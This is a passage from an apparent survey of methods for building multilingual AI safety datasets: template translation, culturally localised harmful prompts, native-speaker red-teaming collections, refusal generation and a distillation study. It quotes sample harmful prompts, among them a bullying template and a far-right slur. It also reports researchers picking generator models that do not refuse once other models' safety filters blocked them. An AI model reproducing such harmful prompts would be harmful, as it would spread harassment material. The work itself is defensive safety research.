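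Much of the dataset is translated without adaptation, including the general prompts and about 10,000 separately generated English examples of adversarial prompts with responses. Translated into nine languages, the adversarial examples could make up to 90,000 of the 386,661 samples.

More recently, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SFT*, built a training collection in five European languages but had no source of harmful prompts in Italian or German. They gave English prompts to a large Qwen model, which wrote culturally appropriate questions directly in the target language, without an intermediate English version. People then reviewed and corrected all 913 Italian and 835 German examples. Reviewing every example is practical for a few hundred in a language with plenty of qualified readers, but harder for 40,000 in Hausa.

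### Translating a template and filling it afterwards

Neuwinger and colleagues observed that the harm in a prompt often depends on a few words. Removing them leaves a harmless sentence with gaps, which a model can translate or rephrase without handling a harmful request. They call the sentence a template and the gaps slots. Each slot has a label for the type of thing that belongs there.

The training data comes from 2,500 English seed prompts in WildGuardMix, expanded into 44 languages. The HarmBench prompts are only for testing. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, handles extraction, translation and filling, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B judges the results.

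One of their published examples, from the HarmBench part, is a request about bullying. The table follows it into German.

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| English seed | A message "encouraging students to join in the harassment or bullying of a classmate" |
| Template | A message encouraging ⟨target group⟩ to join in the ⟨harmful activity⟩ of a ⟨victim role⟩ |
| Translated template | The same sentence in German, with the slot labels still in English |
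| General terms | Local football fans; coordinated harassment; the opposing referee |
| Local terms | The Identitarian Movement; a coordinated harassment campaign; *Passdeutsche* |

In the extraction stage, Gemma replaces the smallest phrases that make the prompt harmful, usually one to three words each. A judge checks that the resulting template makes sense by itself and still implies harm. If the extraction fails, Gemma gets up to two more attempts. The procedure drops prompts whose harm doesn't fit into short phrases, so it probably loses requests that are manipulative only as a whole.

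Gemma then translates the words around the slots. If the judge finds a mistake, Gemma corrects only the faulty passage, for up to three rounds, and the best version stays in the dataset. Gemma also writes two paraphrases of the template. A paraphrase of the German example might be a request for an appeal instead of a message.

Next, Gemma fills the slots in the target language. It writes out every sentence in full because inserting the words mechanically would often produce grammatical errors. For example, the German template has the singular verb *wird*, but "local football fans" needs the plural *werden*. In Zulu, a noun's class affects other words in the sentence, and Slavic languages change a noun's ending according to its role. A final judge checks that the result is harmful, coherent and well written, and that it keeps the original framing.

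The last row of the table comes from a separate localisation pass and contains two terms that would not appear in a translation of the English seed. The Identitarian Movement is a far-right group in Germany and Austria, and *Passdeutsche* ("passport Germans") is a far-right insult for naturalised citizens.

Harmless counterparts come from the same templates with safe terms in the slots, as "Producing refusals, harmless counterparts and preference pairs" explains.

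### Where the local terms come from

Neuwinger and colleagues take local terms from a "cultural card", a structured list of people and things that matter in a place. Gemma generated one for each language except English and Zulu. A card covers groups, organisations, places, historical events, public figures, sensitive concepts, and topics that institutions treat as off limits. For each entry, it records the social context, the grammatical form and the roles in which the entry makes sense.

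A model then decides which entries fit which templates. An entry has to match the slot's type, be historically plausible, have the right level of seriousness and not turn a victim into a perpetrator. Only 28% of the WildGuardMix templates passed. Many prompts, such as those about a flaw in widely used software, probably have no natural place for a local reference.

For low-resource languages, the cards are the weakest point of the procedure. Neuwinger and colleagues developed the instructions on a few languages they know and edited the cards for those languages by hand. For the others, Gemma generated the card and Google's Gemini Flash 3.6 checked it. If both models have little information about Yoruba politics, the check is unlikely to catch what the card leaves out.

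The cards are also short, with between 19 and 68 entries in the training data and a median of 37. Swahili has the fewest, and its five most common entries account for 77% of all local terms in the Swahili prompts. A shortage of text in a language can't be the only reason for a short card, since Russian has just 21 entries while Thai has 68. Each language has only one card, although people speak Swahili in Tanzania, Kenya and several other countries with different politics. Longer cards, written or at least corrected by speakers in each country, would be an improvement that takes relatively little work, because one entry can serve many prompts.

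Localisation can also change the subject of a prompt. The German seed is about school bullying, but the localised version is about organised hostility to naturalised citizens. In a Swiss German example, a prompt about refusing to hire women over 35 becomes one about refusing to hire asylum seekers. A card full of political groups and sensitive concepts tends to shift prompts towards those subjects. The prompts remain harmful, but their category and severity may no longer match the seed's. Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge that a local term can make a prompt more severe than its inherited label suggests, and leave relabelling to future work.

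### How large and varied the template data is

The original template and its two paraphrases make three templates per seed and language. Each gets five sets of terms, which gives up to 15 harmful variants. Neuwinger and colleagues found that more paraphrases or more sets brought diminishing gains. Over 44 languages and 2,500 seeds, the maximum is

3 × 5 × 44 × 2,500 = 1,650,000

harmful prompts with general terms. The dataset has about 1.54 million of these, along with about 207,000 harmless counterparts and 97,120 localised prompts.

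The paper gives the total as "more than 1 million" prompts in the introduction and as 1.8 million later on. Its detailed counts support the larger figure, with 1,473,095 rows for training and 368,820 for testing, or 1,841,915 in all. The HarmBench test set adds another 216,486.

Still, 1.8 million rows from 2,500 seeds is an average of 737 versions of each idea. Localised prompts make up only 5% of the total, partly because they cost more to generate. The dataset therefore consists mostly of translated templates with varied general terms.

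The terms themselves do vary a lot. Neuwinger and colleagues counted how many different ones appear in the slots, treating each language separately.

| Type of slot (WildGuardMix) | Terms inserted | Different terms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General slots in harmful prompts | 3,669,627 | 2,607,162 | 0.71 |
| General slots in localised prompts | 97,554 | 81,126 | 0.83 |
| Local slots in localised prompts | 122,027 | 2,317 | 0.02 |

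Some of this variety is grammatical, since different endings of the same word count as different terms. When Neuwinger and colleagues cut every word to its first five letters, the ratio for general slots in harmful prompts fell from 0.71 to 0.64, which is still high. They found no significant difference between high- and low-resource languages on this measure. This rules out the possibility that the generator repeats a few words in languages it handles poorly. The words could still be wrong, because a model with poor Yoruba could make many different mistakes.

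The prompts often reuse the same names. Across the 35 languages where capital letters make names easy to find, "Elena" is the most common first name, appearing in 30. In Swahili, the five most common names make up 35% of all names. Local names such as Juma in Swahili and Tunde in Yoruba also appear often. Neuwinger and colleagues think repeated names hardly matter for safety, since the harm in a prompt doesn't depend on what a character is called, and they are probably right. Repeated local terms are a bigger concern. If the same few groups appear in most of the localised Swahili prompts, a model could learn to refuse whenever someone mentions them.

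The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes using keywords to vary the prompts. The Qwen team listed keywords for each harm category, had a model write prompts around each keyword, and then translated some of the data. This produces new ideas rather than just new versions of old ones, but the ideas come from the source language.

Baiamonte and colleagues took the opposite approach to MSafeTemp in one small dataset. They divided 520 prompts into five blocks of 104, one per language, so that no prompt appears in two languages. A model trained on this dataset gets 520 different requests instead of the same 104 in five languages, but each language covers only a fifth of the topics.

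### Finding a generator that is willing and permitted

*CultureGuard* uses Mixtral-8x22B because it doesn't refuse to adapt harmful texts and its licence has no restrictions. The paper doesn't list knowledge of the eight target cultures as a reason. A model with better cultural knowledge might have made fewer superficial changes, but it might also have refused more often.

Templates probably make the choice of model less restrictive, at least for translation, but by how much is unknown. Neuwinger and colleagues obtained valid templates in 99.5% of cases, using a 2026 model that they describe as strong on both languages and safety. They report fewer refusals as a benefit of the method, but don't compare it with the same model working on complete prompts. Gemma also has to write complete harmful prompts when it fills the slots, and it produced 94% of the intended number, so it may rarely refuse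 this kind of work even without templates.

Licences rule out many otherwise suitable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid or restrict using their proprietary models' output to build competing models. A dataset with a permissive licence can still contain text from such a model. Baiamonte and colleagues rejected any dataset whose documentation mentioned a commercial model, unless they could regenerate the affected part. They eliminated 45 of their 59 candidates because of licensing or the origin of the text.

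Even MSafeTemp doesn't fully meet this strict standard. Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS have permissive licences, but Gemini, a proprietary model, checked the cultural cards and corrected some of their errors. A cautious company could leave out the 97,120 localised prompts or repeat the check with an open model. The terms of WildGuardMix and HarmBench also still apply to everything derived from them. RefusEU and CultureGuard used GPT models only to label or rate text, which a company's lawyers may or may not treat the same as writing it.

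### How much still comes from English

The table compares the three procedures.

| | RefusEU | *CultureGuard* | MSafeTemp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Categories, activities and styles | English safety dataset | 2,500 English prompts for training |
| Response to refusals | Test two generators and overproduce | Use a generator that doesn't refuse | Hide harmful terms during translation |
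| Main source of variety | Combinations of activity and style | The English dataset | Different terms and paraphrases |
| Local content | Only by chance | Replacements in culture-bound prompts | Terms from cards, in 5% of prompts |
| Main licence concern | GPT-4o-mini as one of the labellers | GPT-4o as a judge of quality | Gemini's corrections to the cards |
| Dependence on English | Categories and styles | Every prompt, and the adaptation itself | Every seed |

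RefusEU depends least on English because its data isn't based on English prompts. But its harm categories come from an American company's guard model, so harms outside those categories are unlikely to appear in the data.

In MSafeTemp, the prompts take their topics from the seeds. Explicit sexual content makes up 27% of the training track and discrimination and related topics make up 9%, in Amharic as in English, because the English sample has roughly these proportions. A cultural card can change who is insulted or defrauded, but not the kind of request. For example, accusations of witchcraft have led to killings in several African countries, but no card entry will produce a request for help accusing a neighbour of witchcraft unless a seed already contains one.

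For a low-resource language, the choice of method also depends on what a model can do in that language. Direct generation needs a model that can write original, idiomatic text, while translation with templates only needs one that can translate a sentence and find suitable words for it. This may be why MSafeTemp covers languages that the other two don't. Of the six languages named earlier as the lowest on the Common Crawl measure, its training data includes Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba, but not Burmese, Khmer or Sinhala. RefusEU and *CultureGuard* include none of the six.

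## Prompts written by native speakers, and what local content adds

Local people know of harms that English seed prompts leave out. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Inuwa-Dutse in which a model, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people.

Native speakers can write prompts with local content, but they cost far more than a language model. They are worth the money only if local content makes a trained model safer, or at least reveals failures that translated prompts miss.

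### Aya Red-teaming

The main human-written collection is Aya Red-teaming. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Russian, Serbian and Filipino to write prompts that might provoke a harmful answer. The writers worked from a list of harm categories and produced about 900 prompts per language, 7,419 in total. They translated each prompt into English, noted its categories and marked the harm as "global" or "local".

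People almost anywhere recognise a global harm as harmful, but understanding a local harm takes some knowledge of a culture, its history or its everyday speech. One of the published Filipino examples is a question about why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous group in the Philippines whom the education system has left out, and a reader who doesn't know this could miss how hostile the question is.

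Local prompts make up 34% of the total, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The writers chose their own subjects and decided which of their prompts counted as local, so the range may reflect differences between the writers more than between the languages.

Nine hundred prompts per language is a good size for a test but small for training. Aakanksha and colleagues therefore took 100 seed prompts per language, 50 global and 50 local, and had Command R+ rephrase them and write alternatives. Command R+ is a multilingual model from Cohere, whose research group ran the project. The training experiments covered only the six languages the base model supported, which left out Serbian and Filipino. The 600 seeds for these languages became 5,457 safety examples, about nine per seed. The model therefore wrote most of the sentences in the training set, working from native speakers' ideas.

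### Newer collections

More recent projects also divide the work between people and models. *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) translated two English safety datasets into Indonesian with Google's translation service. In a sample of 100 translations, those from one dataset read poorly and those from the other were full of foreign references. A native speaker then edited the translations, replacing "social security number" with the Indonesian equivalent, NIK, and the name DeShawn with Slamet.

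Azmi and colleagues wrote 321 prompts by hand about harms specific to Indonesia. These cover religious and ethnic tensions, disputed history, separatism, the supernatural and misuse of Pancasila, the state ideology. The team used QwQ-32B, a Chinese open model, to expand them to 1,042, and people checked every one. The full set has 2,514 prompts. The team kept 500 for testing, in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, and used the other 2,014 for training, in formal Indonesian only.

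The local content in *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), a dataset for guard models, comes from professionals. In an earlier Google project, the Amplify Initiative, 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote 8,091 queries. One query concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the effects of smoking. *UbuntuGuard* used some of the English queries as seeds. For each seed, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should behave, and two other models wrote one dialogue that follows the rules and one that breaks them. Google Translate then put the rules and dialogues into African languages.

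This produced about 15,200 training entries in ten African languages, but all of their wording is machine-translated. Abdullahi and colleagues scored translation quality only in the test data, where they dropped three-quarters of the Igbo entries. The 1,854 Igbo training entries were translated the same way but not filtered, so many are probably poor too.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoDNA, a dataset in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers among the authors corrected Google's translations of an English dataset, Do-Not-Answer, and then rewrote them to suit local life and speech. LoDNA keeps both versions of each prompt, so researchers can compare translation and localisation directly, although Oppong and colleagues describe the localised part as limited in scale.

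The newest collection, *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), uses people mainly as reviewers. xAI's Grok 3 invented about 500 situations for each of ten African languages, set in a country where people speak the language. It wrote two harmless and two harmful English prompts for each situation. Three paid native speakers per language judged whether the situations were plausible and culturally authentic, and labelled the prompts. Annotators also reviewed Google's translations, and the team corrected the faulty ones.

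| Collection | Written by people | Written by models or translation software | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Red-teaming | All original prompts | Variants of 100 seeds per language | 7,419 original prompts, 5,457 training examples |
| IndoSafety | 321 local prompts, edits to translations | Other local prompts, first translations | 2,514 prompts, 2,014 of them for training |
| UbuntuGuard | Seed queries | Rules, dialogues, translations | About 15,200 training and 2,307 test entries in African languages |
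| LoDNA | Corrections and localised versions | First translations | Small set for testing |
| AfriGuard | Labels, reviews of translations | Situations, prompts, first translations | About 2,000 prompts per language, half of them for training |

Of the six languages at the bottom of the Common Crawl list, these collections cover only the three African ones. Some regional sets are larger. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, SEALSBench has 266,000 prompts in nine Southeast Asian languages, but it combines local material with translations.

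### Exposure to harmful text and limits on scale

People who write harmful prompts spend hours thinking about abuse, fraud or self-harm, and local prompts often concern hatred within their own community. Azime and colleagues had participants sign consent forms and paid them more than the average daily wage in their countries. They also provided safety training, extra time, optional breaks and access to support.

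A model wrote the prompts, partly to reduce people's exposure to harmful text. Reading a threat is probably less unpleasant than inventing one, but someone still has to read it. Each AfriGuard annotator labelled about 1,000 harmful prompts, roughly as many as all the Aya writers in one language produced together. Oppong and colleagues kept the work among co-authors and built a tool to reduce the burden. This avoids exposing hired annotators, but it means the size of the dataset depends on how many authors speak each language.

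Finding qualified speakers is difficult even for brief checks. Abdullahi and colleagues recruited one volunteer for each of four languages, and each volunteer reviewed 20 entries. They had no native-speaking reviewers for the other languages.

A model can expand a set of prompts when writers are scarce, but refusals and licences limit the choice of model here too. Azmi and colleagues chose QwQ-32B because the safety filters of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 blocked the sensitive prompts. Cohere's terms forbid training other models on the output of Command R+, so even Cohere's researchers needed an exception.

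Expansion also adds few new ideas. A model can turn one prompt about the Badjao into nine, but the new prompts may not cover the other groups Filipinos insult, or how they insult them. For a developer with a small budget, expanding 500 different prompts from native speakers is probably better than expanding 100, even if the final dataset is the same size.

### Training on local harms alone

Aakanksha and colleagues tested whether local examples make a model safer. They trained an early 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23, Cohere's multilingual model, on examples of global harms only, local harms only, or both. In the results below, safety examples made up 15% of the training data and general examples the rest. They trained one version of each model with SFT alone and another with SFT followed by DPO. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to the human-written prompts.

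The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, with the reduction relative to the untrained base model in brackets.

| Safety examples | Training | Local prompts | Global prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global only | SFT | 11.4 (−56.7%) | 12.7 (−64.8%) |
| Local only | SFT | 10.9 (−58.6%) | 11.0 (−69.5%) |
| Both | SFT | 10.5 (−60.1%) | 12.6 (−65.1%) |
| Global only | SFT, then DPO | 10.7 (−59.3%) | 12.2 (−66.2%) |
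| Local only | SFT, then DPO | 7.6 (−71.1%) | 8.0 (−77.8%) |
| Both | SFT, then DPO | 10.6 (−59.7%) | 12.9 (−64.3%) |

Training on global examples alone reduced local harm by more than half, so a model can learn to refuse many local prompts without seeing any. This is encouraging for languages where nobody has written local examples.

Surprisingly, after DPO, the model trained only on local harms was the safest on both local and global prompts (fifth row), and its advantage was larger on the global ones. This may be because local prompts contain fewer of the standard warning signs, such as words for weapons or drugs, so a model has to learn a broader idea of harm to recognise them as harmful.

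The last row doesn't fit this explanation well. After DPO, the model trained on both local and global examples did no better overall than the model trained only on global ones. If local examples taught a broader idea of harm, mixing in global ones should have reduced the benefit, but it's hard to see why it would eliminate it.

The advantage is also small before DPO, at 0.5 points on local prompts and 1.7 on global ones. DPO increases it to 3.1 and 4.2 points. Only DPO uses the worse response in each pair, so the responses may be the cause. For example, the two responses to a local prompt might have differed more clearly in safety than those to a global prompt, which might not recur in another dataset.

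The local examples also come from only 50 seed prompts per language, and a different 50 might have produced a smaller gap or none. If the local seeds were mostly about hostility to particular groups, the experiment may have compared different kinds of harm rather than local and global content.

The judge is another possible source of error, since GPT-4 found only about half as much harm as human raters did in a sample of answers. It rated the base model's answers as harmful for about 26% of local prompts and 36% of global ones. The local prompts may have been milder, or GPT-4 may have missed harms that a native speaker would notice. But GPT-4 judged all the models, so missing local harms in general wouldn't favour the one trained on local examples. It would also be a poor explanation for the gain on global prompts, which GPT-4 should judge more accurately. If the result is an artefact, the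 examples therefore seem a more likely cause than the judge, although repeating the evaluation with native speakers as judges would be more convincing.

Averages across languages also hide some failures. After DPO on both kinds of harm, harmful answers to French prompts fell by 32.1% overall but increased for local French prompts. None of the six languages is low-resource by the Common Crawl thresholds, so the results are not direct evidence about Hausa or Khmer.

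### Comparing localised and translated training data

The Aya experiment compares two kinds of human-written prompts, but doesn't compare either with translated prompts. *CultureGuard* makes a more direct comparison. NVIDIA's team trained one version of a guard model on translated data and another on data that a model had localised before translation. The average F1 score was 81.69 without localisation and 82.78 with it, a gain of 1.09 points. The table gives the result on each test, averaged over the available languages.

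| Test | Translated only | Localised and translated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard, prompts | 84.84 | 85.58 | +0.74 |
| CultureGuard, responses | 85.46 | 85.56 | +0.10 |
| PolyGuardPrompts, prompts | 74.85 | 78.88 | +4.03 |
| PolyGuardPrompts, responses | 71.38 | 70.82 | −0.56 |
| RTP-LX | 90.39 | 89.87 | −0.52 |
| MultiJail | 92.91 | 93.69 | +0.78 |
| XSafety | 59.88 | 62.90 | +3.02 |
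| Aya Red-teaming | 93.81 | 94.90 | +1.09 |

About four-fifths of the total gain comes from PolyGuardPrompts (prompts only) and XSafety. Both contain a lot of translated English material, so local knowledge should help most on other benchmarks. The gain on Aya Red-teaming, which has local prompts, was ordinary. Results got slightly worse on RTP-LX, which was designed to capture culturally specific toxicity.

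This pattern suggests that localisation may have helped by making the data more varied rather than by teaching the model about other cultures. Cleaner labels could also have contributed, because the jury of models removed adapted texts whose label had changed. The team's later quality filter added 1.05 points, nearly as much as localisation. Still, a model did all the localising, sometimes superficially, so the small gain doesn't rule out a larger one from prompts written by native speakers.

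Singapore's government technology agency reports a much larger benefit from local data. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a small guard model for Singapore. Its average F1 was 80.3 when trained only on comments from Singaporean forums, 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets, and 81.5 when trained on both. The comments differ from the English datasets in language, source and style as well as in culture, and the team's own test set draws on the same kind of forum comments. The result strongly supports training on text that resembles what users will write, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from local content.

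Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini translate the Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil. They measured the effect on F1 scores in three Tamil tests (RabakBench, SGHateCheck and SGToxicGuard, left to right in the table).

| Training data | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final model: Singlish and some English | 66.5 | 64.5 | 71.5 |
| Singlish only | 50.9 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
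| Singlish plus Malay and Tamil translations | 23.1 | 36.5 | 23.1 |
| Tamil translations only | 21.2 | 21.3 | 9.2 |

Adding translations to the Singlish data lowered the score on every test. A guard model did better in Tamil with almost no Tamil in its training data than with thousands of machine-translated comments. The translated comments were already local, so this result shows that bad translation can ruin local content, although Lemofouet and colleagues cite it as a reason to build localised datasets. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translator lost the toxicity or misunderstood the context, which fits the softened Tamil insults that Ge and colleagues found with the same translation model. A better translator might have given a different result.

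Local data from other countries didn't help either. Tan and colleagues tried adding Aya Red-teaming to the training set but dropped it because it lowered the scores. Prompts about tensions in the Philippines or Russia may not help a filter in Singapore much. But a model had also relabelled the prompts to fit Singapore's categories, and any mistakes it made could have lowered the scores too.

IndoSafety reports the clearest results for assistants trained on partly local data. Azmi and colleagues fine-tuned Sailor2, a Southeast Asian model that gave more unsafe answers than any of the other nine they tested. On the 500 formal Indonesian test prompts, unsafe answers fell from 201 to 35. In Javanese they fell from 196 to 45, although the training data contained no Javanese.

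Unsafe answers fell by about as much for general harms as for Indonesian ones. In formal Indonesian, they fell by 83% on the general prompts (from 144 to 24) and by 81% on the region-specific ones (from 57 to 11). Azmi and colleagues trained on both kinds together and did not train a version on translated prompts alone, so it is unclear how much the local prompts contributed to the second figure, if at all. That figure may also be too favourable, because the team expanded the handwritten prompts before dividing them between training and testing, so variants of the same idea could be in both sets.

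Azime and colleagues also report safer responses after fine-tuning on AfriGuard, again without comparing against a version trained only on translated data. A fairly simple experiment would settle whether native-written prompts work better than translations. Researchers would train one copy of an assistant on corrected translations and another on the same number of native-written prompts in the same language, keeping harm categories and response quality similar, and native speakers would judge the answers. LoDNA's paired prompts could provide part of the material.

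### Localised prompts as tests

A localised prompt can be useful in a test even if training on it adds nothing. MSafeTemp has translated and localised versions of the same templates, so Neuwinger and colleagues could compare their effects on leading open models. Localised prompts had a lower attack success rate than translated ones for five of seven models on HarmBench and six of seven on WildGuardMix. On HarmBench, the rate fell from 13.0% to 6.0% for Apertus-70B and from 5.3% to 2.6% for Llama-3.3, but rose from 10.1% to 12.2% for Apertus-8B.

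Localised prompts are therefore usually no harder for a model to refuse, and often easier. This may be partly because the cultural cards include many extremist groups and political controversies, which a model may recognise as sensitive more readily than general terms.

The two versions did expose different failures. Neuwinger and colleagues kept the wording fixed, changed only the terms in the slots and calculated

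overlap = requests that fail with both kinds of term / requests that fail with at least one

The overlap was between 0.40 and 0.45, meaning that of every 100 requests that produced a harmful answer with at least one kind of term, 40 to 45 did so with both. About 45% of the other 55 to 60 did so only with local terms, so testing with general terms alone would have missed roughly 26 of the 100.

Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that localised data exposes failures that translation alone misses. It did in their test, but the local content may not be the reason. They also found that many templates fail with some general terms and not with others, and that testing only one set of terms misses about half of the vulnerable templates. The failures found with two different sets of general terms might therefore overlap just as little as those found with local and general terms. The nearly even split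 between local-only and general-only failures is consistent with the local terms being simply another set. Comparing the two overlaps would show whether local terms add anything beyond variety.

LoDNA allows a similar comparison in lower-resource languages, except that native speakers, not a model, localised the prompts. Oppong and colleagues estimated the probability that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters would begin an answer with a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or its equivalent in the target language. The average was 1.05% for literal translations and 1.15% for localised prompts. This measure misses refusals that are worded differently or in an unexpected language, but it gives no sign that localised prompts are harder.

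They also examined the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. The average difference between activations for harmful and safe English prompts gives a vector r, which Oppong and colleagues call the refusal direction. A second vector, s, is the same difference for harmful prompts in an African language. The share of the English signal that survives is

retained signal = 100% × (s · r) / (r · r)

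For literal translations, three models retained less than 10% in every case except Llama in Swahili, which retained 27.3%. Localisation changed these figures by at most about three points. It lowered them in Hausa and Twi in all three models and had mixed effects in Amharic and Swahili.

Most of the refusals had thus disappeared with the change of language, before anyone localised the prompts. When a model almost never refuses a correct translation, as here, localised prompts can't lower its refusal rate much further. A developer testing such a model could start with corrected translations, which are cheaper, and pay for localised prompts once the model refuses most of the translated ones.

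## Producing refusals, harmless counterparts and preference pairs

Every prompt in an assistant's training data needs a response for the model to imitate. A developer can translate an English refusal, have a stronger multilingual model write a new one, or use text from the model being trained.

### Where the responses come from

Translation is the cheapest option if the English dataset already has good refusals. But translated text often keeps the word order and phrasing of the original, which makes it stiff (known as translationese), and supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write that way. Translation also keeps details that don't apply locally. For example, a refusal translated into Hausa might send a distressed user in Kano to 988, the American crisis line, which can't help them there.

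For ordinary requests, Aakanksha and colleagues compared translated answers with newly generated ones. They took 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a general English preference dataset, and translated each prompt and its better answer with NLLB. Command R+ then wrote a second answer directly in the target language. GPT-4 preferred Command R+'s answer to the translation 56% of the time overall and closer to 70% of the time in most languages. If both figures are right, the rate in at least one language was far below 50%. English is a likely candidate because its original answers needed no translation.

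These pairs were meant to steer the model away from translationese, and they probably did when Command R+'s fresh answer won. But GPT-4 judged each answer as a whole, so the fresh answer may sometimes have won for its content rather than for sounding more natural.

Newer projects mostly have a strong model write the responses. For their October 2026 collection, Baiamonte and colleagues took some of their prompts from AdvBench, an English dataset that pairs harmful prompts with harmful answers. They discarded the answers and had a large Qwen model write safe ones. The same model answered the Aya prompts and 1,250 prompts that team members wrote or that were based on their work. The three safety sets have 5,414 examples in total, about 1% of the whole collection, and people reviewed every example.

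Newly generated responses can also contain language errors. For RefusEU, Krasnodębska and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B write refusals in each of the 12 languages. The published Slovak example begins *Omlouvám sa*, which combines the Czech verb for "I apologise" with a Slovak pronoun, instead of the correct *Ospravedlňujem sa*. An automatic language check is unlikely to catch this because the rest of the text is Slovak, and a reviewer who reads an English translation sees only "I am sorry". If many refusals open this way, a model trained on them will learn the mistake, since the opening is the most repetitive part of a refusal.

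Training a model on its own responses avoids making it imitate someone else's style. But those responses can't be better than what the model already writes, so developers use them mainly in preference training, after first fine-tuning the model on responses from other sources.

### Stock refusals, explanations and replies in the wrong language

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B answers nearly every harmful prompt in the RefusEU test, whether in English or Latvian, with the same English sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." It has the lowest attack success rate of the models Krasnodębska and colleagues tested, at no more than 2% in any language.

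A stock refusal is useful as training data because it is short, a native speaker can correct it once for the whole dataset, and it contains no facts that could be wrong. But users don't learn from it what was wrong with their request or what they could do instead, so someone whose harmless question sounded suspicious won't know how to rephrase it.

Under the RefusEU instruction, a refusal should be firm but respectful, explain why the request is unsafe and describe the possible consequences. For example, the reply to the Slovenian question about a false insurance claim is a refusal that points out that the request involves a false claim. The refusal doesn't have to include local help, such as the name of an ombudsman or a crisis line in the user's country.

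Explanations also create more opportunities for mistakes. The Slovak prompt mentioned earlier cites a numbered law on intellectual property, and the refusal repeats the number and explains what the law protects. If the generator invented the law, the preferred response trains the model to state it as fact. Contact details for local services carry the same risk, and a wrong telephone number could do more harm than a wrong law. A short list of services that a local person has checked would be safer than letting a model generate the details.

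For MSafeTemp, Neuwinger and colleagues had Gemma write brief, compact and full refusals, because varying the length should keep a model trained on them from learning a single formula. They also mixed in general instruction data, but first removed every reply that opens with a refusal, so that this data couldn't add refusals of unknown quality.

English refusals can get into the data for other languages in at least two ways. A developer may translate the prompts but leave the stored responses in English, or the generator may switch to English on its own, as GPT-OSS-20B does. In the RefusEU tests, Mistral models also sometimes replied in English to prompts in the smaller languages. A safety filter won't catch an English refusal to a Latvian prompt, because the response is safe.

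Supervised fine-tuning on such examples teaches the model to answer Latvian speakers in English. A preference pair can be worse if the preferred response is an English refusal and the rejected one is a harmful answer in Latvian, because training then rewards the switch to English along with the refusal. Krasnodębska and colleagues therefore ran a language-identification program on both responses and discarded those in the wrong language.

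### A teacher whose careful answers made students less safe

Training a model to copy the refusals of one that is already safe can make it less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They used distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher".

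The teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, which responded to all 28,190 XSafety prompts in ten languages. Zhang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train three student models on these responses. They then tested the students on MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the MultiJail prompts. The table gives the students' percentages.

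| Student | Before training | Trained on all responses | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The paper's headline result, Gemma's increase of 16.6 points, comes from the worst of five training runs, but the average increase was 14.7 points, so the effect is solid. Llama's four runs average 12.4%, practically the same as before training, so the effect on Llama is not solid, although it gave more irrelevant or garbled answers in three of the runs. Larger models from the same three families, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by between 0.9 and 8.4 points.

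Zhang and colleagues trace much of the damage to "boundary" refusals, which stay safe but discuss the sensitive subject in depth. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini gave an answer that mentioned motorways and employment but described them as inseparable from the regime's crimes. Gemma's answer after training has a similar structure but gives more space to ideas that had "resonated" with Germans. A model judge classified 33.1% of the teacher's responses as boundary refusals and 57.2% as simple refusals, which decline plainly.

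A simple explanation is that supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the next word, and a boundary refusal starts much like an ordinary answer. A small student model can learn to begin with an essay on the subject without learning where the teacher would stop.

Training only on the simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were before training. Gemma gave roughly half as many unsafe answers as it did after training on the unfiltered data, but still more than before training. However, besides boundary refusals, the filter also removed the 9.7% of responses that were in neither class, a group that includes outright harmful and irrelevant answers. It also shrank the training set by 43%, which gives the student less opportunity to lose what it knew. Training on a random sample of the same size would have separated these effects.

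Zhang and colleagues suggest two further causes: students may amplify the teacher's own weaknesses, and narrow training can erase earlier skills. The second happened to some extent, as accuracy on school maths problems fell by 5 to 8 points. But accuracy fell by about as much after filtering, when Llama and Qwen had become safer, so a general loss of skills can't be the main reason for their unsafe answers. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues credit the method with better resistance in both high- and low-resource languages, but overall that is true only of Llama and Qwen after filtering.

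The explained refusals in RefusEU can still be reasonable, because the judge's definition allows a simple refusal to be any length as long as it clearly declines and stays out of the sensitive subject. Most of the published RefusEU refusals decline in the first sentence and explain afterwards. That order seems a sensible precaution for any developer who wants reasons in the data, especially when the student model is small.

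### How preference pairs are built

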